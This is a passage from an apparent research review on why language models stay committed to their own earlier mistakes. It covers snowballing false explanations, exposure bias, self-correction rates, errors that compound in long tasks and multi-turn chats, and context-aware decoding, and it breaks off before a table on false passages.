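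Their argument rests on a theorem from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). In one pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve for any input length. If a standard conjecture is true, this class does not include deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Roughly, each layer can extend a route by only a limited distance, so a long enough route needs more layers than the model has. Writing out the steps removes this limit, because the model makes another pass for each new token and can use the results it has already written. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that a transformer with enough written reasoning can solve a closely related problem.

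However, the theorem applies only to large inputs, and 14 cities is a small network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough in principle for a network of 128 points. The flight questions are easier still, because they all share one simple layout. In the published example, the question is whether city B connects to city E. The only flight into E leaves from H, the only flight into H leaves from N, and no flight goes to N, so tracing the route back two steps from E shows that B does not connect to it. The prime questions cover a range with only about 2,100 primes, which a large model could have memorised.

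So the theorem does not explain these failures, but there is good evidence that the models could not in practice answer the prime questions in one pass. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, mixed the same 500 primes with 500 composite numbers, which have smaller factors. Two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, told to answer only yes or no, scored between 50.5% and 60.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

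### Training on other people's text

A wrong first word need not lead to a false explanation, since the model could retract it. GPT-4 did so in a few cases but usually did not, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to exposure bias. In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token from genuine preceding text, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have long disagreed about how much this mismatch matters, but its tests on a small GPT-2 model found that the mismatch made errors accumulate.

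The problem also affects models trained with newer methods. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied a small Qwen3 model that had learned to reason by imitating solutions from larger models. Because it was trained only on their text, it became increasingly prone to error when its own text deviated from theirs.

*Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise beyond the contexts used in training. On this view, snowballing is a kind of poor out-of-distribution performance, but memorised facts play no special part in it.

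The description fits GPT-4's factors only loosely. "No, 9677 is not a prime number" is an ordinary sentence, and a textbook that contained it would go on to give the factors, as GPT-4 tried to do. The case was unfamiliar because the sentence was false, and training gives a model few examples of writers who make such a mistake and then take it back.

### Sets with only one right answer

Accuracy is hard to interpret here because every question in a set has the same correct answer. A model that always answered "no" would get every flight and senator question right and every prime question wrong. GPT-4 mostly answered "no" about primes and "yes" about the rest, so it had no single default, but it may have had a different default for each type of question.

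Chen and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called about 99% of their numbers composite, which gave it an accuracy of 51.1% on the mixed set of primes and composites. It would have got nearly every answer wrong on a test of primes alone and nearly every answer right on a test of composites alone. Similarly, ChatGPT's lower error rate on the senator questions may only mean that it was more inclined to answer "no".

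The separate-session check has a similar flaw, because every claim in it was false. A model that rejected everything would score 100% even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. "No" is also the best guess for a model that can't work out the answer, since only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13, and only 12 of the 182 possible direct routes between the cities exist. The researchers could have ruled this out by including true claims, such as that 9685 is divisible by 13, but they report no such control.

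This undermines the conclusion that GPT-4 knew its claims were false more than it undermines snowballing. The model made a claim after giving a wrong answer, but denied the same claim when that answer was not in the context. Even if the denial was only a habit, something in the first session overrode it. The wrong answer may not have been the only cause, because inventing a factor is a different task from judging one. A better comparison would be to have the model judge the same claim with and without its earlier answer in the context.

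### Reasoning before the answer

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, the average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. Both models answered every senator question correctly. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 involved snowballing. A mistake partway through the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong first word. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, then made up a third to match.

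The improvement on primes is partly doubtful. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, probably the one Zhang and colleagues used, almost always called these numbers prime. When reasoning step by step, it listed the right factors to try and then stated that none worked, without doing any division. A model that does this makes few mistakes on a set containing only primes. Step-by-step reasoning did raise the same version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% on the mixed set, but more than half of the composite numbers in that range are even, which made many of them easy to spot.

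A wrong first word does not always determine what comes next. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, when asked whether a number was prime, tended to answer "No" and then reason its way to the conclusion that it was, without making up any factors.

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of it in leading models, which leaned toward one answer because of the form of the question and then wrote reasons to match. Sometimes a model cited different facts for two versions of the same question. In such cases, having the model write its reasoning first does not stop it from settling on an answer beforehand.

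### Whether later models correct themselves

ChatGPT and GPT-4 date from before thinking models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested both older and newer kinds of model by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would correct it. When the same statement stood in the model's reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui measures the difference as

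blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when a mistake is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of a user's mistakes but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while thinking models had little or none.

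Part of the blind spot may come from a tendency to stop once a reply contains an answer and looks finished, rather than from a commitment to the error. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own replies, and from 79.3% when "Wait" followed them. With thinking turned on, it recovered from 89.4%.

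Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five common fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of text from thinking models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76%. This supports the exposure-bias explanation, since the added examples contain mistakes and their corrections.

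Models fix planted mistakes more easily than natural ones. When Tsui showed models errors they had made, as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues reported far higher rates, 67% and 87%, probably because their check picked out one simple claim and asked only whether it was true.

Thinking models also seldom change their own first answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of them wrote after first reaching an answer to problems from five mathematics sets. Over 90% of these checks left the answer, or at least whether it was right, unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks together raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models may keep their first answers for reasons other than over-commitment. Many of the answers were right, and a good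 check should confirm them, while others may have been too hard for the model to fix.

Questioning from a user can prompt more corrections if the model has room to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its response, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The effect on accuracy is

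change = share wrong × correction rate − share right × abandonment rate

The model initially answered 66% of the questions correctly. With longer responses, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers but changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2% − 0.66 × 13.6%). With shorter responses, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Models in earlier tests may therefore have seemed stubborn partly because they had too little space to reconsider. But four-option questions inflate the correction rate, since a model that always switched to another option at random would correct a third of its mistakes.

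### When a model can see its first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the written answer itself. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The researchers left the first answer visible in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

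Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new evidence about the city but made it much more confident. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

Three variations help to explain the effect:

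- The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model had no memorised facts to draw on. The effect was about as large, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.
- They told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared.
- They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying, and it usually gave up an answer that was obviously wrong.

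Gemma could give too much weight both to its own answer and to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, such advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify.

### One bias or two

The wrong first answer may come from memory. A model might answer "yes" about a New Hampshire senator because it strongly associates the state with certain names. But it might equally be guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. A model can also answer wrongly while still giving the right answer a good chance. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 20% when the model began its reply.

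After that first answer, the bias toward memory seems to reverse. GPT-4 had memorised that Hale went to Bowdoin, and only the "yes" it had just written supported Pennsylvania. In the odds equation, snowballing gives the model's own earlier words too much weight, whereas memory bias would give them too little.

Only the senator questions set the model's own answer against a fact it has memorised. The prime questions test calculation more than recall. In the flight questions, the prompt lists the available flights, so a model that makes one up favours its own answer over the list, and both are in its context. Both models snowballed most often on these questions, although they hardly involve memory.

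The two could still plausibly be explained as one bias, but only by defining memory too broadly. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains both through learned associations between sequences of words. A false premise in the context strengthens the association with a false continuation, much as mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, GPT-4 produced 13 × 745 because, in its training data, factors usually follow the statement that a number is not prime. But copying a name from a passage is also a learned habit, so if such habits count as memory, following the context is a kind of memory bias too. GPT-4 had also presumably never memorised the false product itself.

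The case for a single bias would be stronger if the model committed to its answer before writing it. Hiding the written answer should make little difference if a memorised belief fixes both the first answer and the explanation, but should lead the model to change its answer more often if the written answer is responsible. Kumaran and colleagues found that hiding the answer more than doubled the rate of change, and that the effect was just as strong for invented cities. Both results favour two separate biases.

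They also show that over-commitment is more specific than trust in context, because the effect disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. Jeripity Venkata's results for GPT-5.5 fit this. The model accepted a contradiction less often when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation than when the prompt quoted it.

A more direct test would use the methods that remove or strengthen memory heads and context heads. Researchers could choose facts that a model knows, start its reply with a wrong answer and let it write the explanation. If one bias causes both problems, removing memory heads should make the model follow contradicting passages more often and make up fewer false explanations. If there are two opposing biases, the same change should make the false explanations more common.

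## Errors that build up over long tasks and long answers

A model that gives a wrong answer can go on to give a false explanation for it in the same reply. Tasks with hundreds of steps, and answers with dozens of factual claims, have many more points at which an early mistake can lead to another. Some of these tasks involve no memorised facts, so researchers can use them to test whether errors build up even when memory bias cannot be the cause.

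### A sum that needs no memorised facts

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a random whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the user named "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies were 88 and then 57. The prompt contained everything the model needed, and because the numbers were random, the model could not have memorised a competing answer during training.

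How long a model should last depends on its accuracy at each step. If it gets every step right with the same probability p, and no step affects the next, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693 steps, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in step accuracy makes the achievable task ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake.

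In practice, accuracy did not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but by step 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that is an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step, so accuracy was lower on later steps than on the first. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty was in keeping a running total.

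### Planting errors in the history

The decline in accuracy over a conversation could come from the longer context or from the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier total was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the longer context. If accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, with the length unchanged, the wrong totals were responsible.

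A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so models lost marks only for new mistakes.

Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so greater size had largely removed the decline due to length. But their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

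Sinha and colleagues write in a figure caption that larger model size increases self-conditioning, but in the main text they claim only that larger size does not reduce it. The weaker claim is safer, because a model that scores close to 100% with a correct history can lose more accuracy than one that already scored badly.

One suggestion is that self-conditioning comes from the same ability as in-context learning, because a long record of wrong sums makes another wrong sum a more plausible continuation.

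Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring the mistakes rather than correcting them.

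Prompting a model to reason step by step was not enough. Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. When the researchers filled the history with machine-generated reasoning that contained errors, accuracy still fell.

This experiment is strong evidence against the third claim as a general explanation. Wrong totals made further mistakes more likely, although the model had no memorised total to favour. The harmful influence came entirely from the context, so weakening memory bias would not have removed it. However, self-conditioning differs slightly from over-commitment, because the model makes new mistakes instead of supporting an old one.

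The result is also relevant to the second claim when "out-of-distribution" means longer than usual. On at least one task, models do worse as the length grows, even though no memorised answer competes with the right one.

### A wrong count carried forward

An early error can also spoil a long task without making the model more likely to make later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, reuse intermediate tables, code and plans as if they were correct. A missing filter in an early database query can then distort everything built on its results, even if the agent handles each later step well.

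*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) uses a task that separates several kinds of failure. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

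The count was never wrong in 8,000 replies, and the error rate for codes and sums stayed roughly level. But the chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of this rise came from the test's design, because a code could repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run. But false alarms also increased, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

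Self-conditioning does not seem to explain all of the increase. When Serval counted only the steps before a model's first mistake of any kind, duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The numbers are small, but they suggest the model was also confusing or losing track of old records.

Serval then planted one error, making the count in the model's own reply 10 too high around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. This is inheritance rather than self-conditioning, because adding 1 to a wrong count is a correct step under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. It also doesn't show unusual resistance to correction, since the task required the model to continue a count and nothing in the new records contradicted it. As with the running sum, memorised facts played no part.

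### Long answers about real people

Biographies do depend on memorised facts, so they are a harder case. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models from three families write long factual answers with thinking turned off. Claude, with access to web search, split most of the answers into separate claims and checked whether it could find support for each.

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their answers degrade more. The measure is

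degradation = (unsupported share at the end − share at the start) ÷ share at the start

The shares at the end follow from the published figures. For FActScore, a set of biography prompts, the Qwen3 models come out as follows.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Degradation | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 5.2 |
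| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

From the start of an answer to the end, the share of unsupported claims rises from about 14% to about 45% for the 32-billion-weight model, and from 97% to 99% for the smallest model, which has little room to get worse. The larger model is still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest is at the beginning. Among models with 4 billion weights or more, the rise is between 20 and 32 points with no steady trend, so much of the growth in relative degradation with model size comes from dividing by a smaller starting share.

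Earlier errors may not cause the whole rise. A biography usually begins with well-known facts, such as the person's profession, and moves on to more obscure ones. A model could do worse on the obscure facts even if everything it had already written were true.

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. The measurement used only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to exclude topics the model knew nothing about.

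| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises steadily with size, which Chakrabarti takes as a sign that bigger models snowball faster. But the gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights and 21 at both larger sizes. So beyond the smallest model, the ratio grows because true claims become more common, not because a false claim adds more to the risk of another. Neighbouring claims are also often about the same thing, such as a person's schooling, and a model that knows little about it may get several wrong independently.

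### Comparing a model with a stronger one

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with an "oracle", usually a larger model from the same family. For every possible next token, the disagreement between them is

δ = ln(model's probability) − ln(oracle's probability)

Chakrabarti calls the average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, the bias. (This has nothing to do with memory bias.) The variance of δ shows how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the possible tokens. The two add up exactly:

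average of δ² = bias² + variance

Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 50% each, while the oracle gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for the first name and 1.61 for the second. The bias is 0.51, which contributes 0.26 to the total, and the variance contributes 1.21. Most of the disagreement comes from the variance, because the model might write either name and the oracle gives one a much lower probability than the other.

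When a model wrote its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty jumped, then fell halfway to its later level in less than one token. The spread (measured as a standard deviation) took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall halfway. A model can therefore look confident again while its preferences still differ sharply from those of a better-informed model. This is a problem for methods that use the model's own uncertainty to detect false claims.

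Chakrabarti then reduced the variance of δ directly, while keeping its average fixed, by adjusting the model's probabilities at points where the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by between 35% and 74% in six models. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Increasing the variance did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the benefit there did not come simply from disturbing the text.

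The method needs a stronger model running alongside the first, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The figures are therefore an upper limit, as Chakrabarti acknowledges. The intervention changes how the model picks its next words but leaves the text already written unchanged, so it cannot show that an earlier false claim caused the later ones. Replacing a false claim with a true one and letting the model continue would be closer to Sinha and colleagues' test.

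A second test applied the adjustment only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But the test included only pairs in which both claims were originally unsupported, so almost any change in wording could have made some of the second claims true.

Knowledge clearly matters in these answers, since models with more of it make fewer false claims. But a gap in knowledge is different from a bias toward memorised facts. If an invented claim does lead to others, the model is relying on text it has just written.

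### Answering before the user has finished

In conversation, the early error is often an assumption. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which leaves a net gain of 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

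Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the user put all the pieces into one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces did little harm. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models mostly became less consistent. Their best runs on a given task were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

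Laban and Hayashi attribute much of this to premature answers. On coding and mathematics, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so the problems in the two groups may have differed. Correct programs written over several turns were also 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, which suggests that they still contained code left over from earlier attempts.

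Earlier turns in a conversation can make a model do worse even when the final message restates all the information. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when all the pieces of a task came in one message and 59.1% when they came one by one. When the user also restated everything at the end, it scored 76.6%. That was still 14 points lower than with the single message, although the recap contained the same information and the model had already had several chances to answer.

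The thinking models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much as the other models, although thinking removed self-conditioning in the running sum. The results may differ because a thinking model can recalculate a sum from the numbers, but a mistaken assumption about what the user wants can look like part of the task. Laban and Hayashi note that the thinking models wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions for the model to confuse with the user's requirements.

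*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the simulated users, who never objected when a model made a wrong assumption. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intentions clearer recovered much of the lost performance. This shows that better input can prevent the failure, but it doesn't explain the drop in the recap test, where the user had finally stated everything.

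Newer models also have trouble when a user reveals or revises a request over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found relative drops in performance of up to about 30%, with DeepSeek V3.2 among the worst cases. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed actions without finishing. These tests do not separate the effect of the model's earlier replies from the difficulty of following a changing request.

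### Removing the model's own replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested that influence more directly. They repeated the mathematics conversations but hid the model's earlier replies, leaving only the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In the recovered cases, they found that when the replies were visible, models had carried forward invented details or concluded from their own faulty reasoning that a problem was impossible.

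They also looked at real conversations. In one, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier code still in its context, the model copied a setting meant for UMAP into the new code, which caused a bug. Another model flagged this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 errors of the three most common kinds disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but it shows little about how strongly the model favoured the earlier replies, because the model could not copy code that was no longer there.

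The earlier replies in this test came from a stored collection of ChatGPT conversations, so GPT-5.2 was giving undue weight to text it had not written but that appeared where its own replies would be. In one case it apologised for the unrelated filler as though the text were its own. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a visible first answer lost its influence when they attributed it to another model.

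*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) turns the idea into an inequality for tasks that a user reveals gradually:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

This holds on average, and only for that kind of task. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, leaving out the model's replies slightly reduced quality, because users sometimes refer to them. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text.

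### Shorter histories, reminders and training

Trimming the history also helped with the running sum. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it had, the longer it kept the sum accurate. The task is unusually well suited to this remedy because the model needs only the last total and the new word. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a more general version, which trains a model to summarise its earlier work so that it continues to behave as it would with a short context.

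Shortening an agent's history can make it loop more often, because an agent that cannot see what it has already tried is more likely to try it again. *DeLoop* (2026) counts an agent as looping if it repeats an action and gets the same result as before. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3% when it had a summary.

This complicates the evidence that agents suffer from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In many of these, the agent repeated the same unsuccessful step. If agents loop more often when they see less of their history, some of these failures may come from losing track of earlier mistakes rather than imitating them.

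Another approach is to correct the history instead of shortening it. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model that saw its own earlier radio messages with one that saw what the real controllers had said. With simple prompts, this made no difference. With an overly detailed prompt, the model that saw its own messages went off track within ten turns and never recovered. In one dialogue, it answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the aircraft over to the next controller, but it made the handover correctly when it saw the true history. However, the true history also led the model to make up wind and pressure values, because the real controllers had given such readings.

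Serval tested whether reminders of the correct count keep Qwen3-8B from losing count over runs of 200 steps. Irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. It never lost count when a line with the correct count was added before each record, but it made errors in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced that line. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 8 stayed correct for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminders in this experiment came from software that already had the correct count, and a reliable source is harder to find in practice.

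Asking a model to check itself did not work well for the running sum. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each step. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks took up so much text. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Training on the model's own failures looks more promising, at least for loops. *DeLoop* searches an agent's past runs for repeated actions, pairs each one with a later action that made progress, and trains the model to prefer the later one, all without human labels. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B it fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

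## Methods that make a model rely more on context

These methods change how much a model relies on its context, whereas removing the model's earlier errors from its history changes the context itself. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether reducing memory bias also improves performance on unfamiliar inputs. Longpre and colleagues improved this performance by training on altered passages, but doing so also made the training data larger and more varied, which may explain some of the gain. Researchers also need to test each method with false documents, because a model can lose its memory bias simply by accepting whatever it reads more readily.

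### One answer from each source

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni et al., 2022) trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. It fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight T5 on Natural Questions, pairing the questions with four kinds of passage. The table shows the examples for the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

| Kind of example | Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
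|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Lists the neighbours of Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | The same text with "Brazil" for "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | Describes a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

They also trained some models on only some of these kinds, and trained others to give only the passage's answer. The next table shows how often the models' answer from the passage was right, which for altered passages means giving the substitute.

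| Training examples | Answers given | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | One | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| Factual, counterfactual | One | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Factual, empty, random | One | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| All four | One | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| All four | Two | 78.1% | 84.9% |

The training examples reduced the bias, and asking for a second answer made almost no difference to the first. Strict marking partly explains the small loss on original passages. Neeman and colleagues read the 73 questions on which the ordinary model was marked right and the two-answer model was marked wrong. In 14 of them, the two-answer model was also right but had worded the answer differently, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte".

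Separating the two sources required training on all four kinds of example. On altered passages, the model trained on all four gave the same answer for both sources 18% of the time, compared with 92% for a model trained without the empty and random passages.

The "memory" answer came partly from fine-tuning and partly from the passage. With no passage, it was correct 31% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the correct answer had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. With an altered passage, its accuracy rose to 45%, presumably because the unaltered details hinted at the original name. This supports the objection that an answer that seems memorised may come from clues in the altered passage.

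The only out-of-distribution test used questions from the same collection whose answers were new to the model. When given the original passages, all the models did slightly worse on these questions, and the differences between training methods stayed much the same, so there is no sign that any method especially helps with unfamiliar questions. The first answer is meant to follow the passage, so it is false when the passage is false. The second answer may be right, but the user still has to choose between them.

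### Counting the passage more than once

Context-aware decoding, the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*, needs no training. The software runs the model with and without the passage and scores each possible next token:

score = (1 + a) × ln p(with passage) − a × ln p(without passage)

The setting a controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a passage says that London is the capital of France. With the passage, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.5 and London 0.4. Without it, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. With a = 1, the scores are

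- Paris: 2 × ln 0.5 − ln 0.9 = −1.28
- London: 2 × ln 0.4 − ln 0.05 = 1.16

so London wins, although Paris was ahead even with the passage.

The odds equation shows what has happened. The odds of Paris against London were 18 to 1 without the passage and 1.25 to 1 with it, so the passage divided them by 14.4. Context-aware decoding divides them by 14.4 again, which makes them about 11.5 to 1 in favour of London. In general,

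adjusted odds = odds without the passage × (weight of the passage)^(1 + a)

The method therefore leaves the prior odds unchanged and counts the passage more than once. This is a sensible correction for a model that gives evidence too little weight, as the base models tested by Imran and colleagues did. With their typical slope of 0.4, setting a = 1.5 would restore the correct weight. If a model already weighs evidence correctly, any positive a would give it too much weight.

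With a = 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original passages. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on these questions, gained less on the swapped passages (73.0% to 77.1% for the largest version) and lost a little on the originals (85.5% to 82.5%).

*Trusting Your Evidence* suggests that models rely too much on memory when a passage contains knowledge outside their training distribution. This is close to the second claim, but the experiments did not compare familiar with unfamiliar material. The passage's answer was also always counted as correct, so the experiments could not show any harm from false passages. The method also doubles the computation because it runs the model twice, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out.

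Newer models did much worse. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same setting on Llama 3 8B, and its exact-match score on Natural Questions fell from 31.6% to 14.8%, even though the passages were true. Much of the loss came from badly formed output rather than from choosing the wrong source. Llama 3 8B often gave the right answer and then went on copying the passage, which exact match counts as an error. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, for example answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark", and Mistral 7B sometimes printed rows of underscores.

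The underscores result from the formula, which, with a = 1, ranks tokens by the square of their probability with the passage, divided by their probability without it. London scores 3.2 and Paris 0.28, but a meaningless token with a probability of 0.002 with the passage and 0.000001 without it scores 4, so it ranks above both.

Context-aware decoding can also produce an answer that the model would not ordinarily give, with or without a passage. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both without a passage and with one that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor. They propose using the model's output without the passage whenever it nearly matches the output with the passage and the model is confident in it.

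### When the passage is wrong

Jiang and colleagues also directly tested how models respond to false passages. They first identified facts that each model had memorised, then gave it true or false passages about them. The table shows exact-match scores against the true answer.

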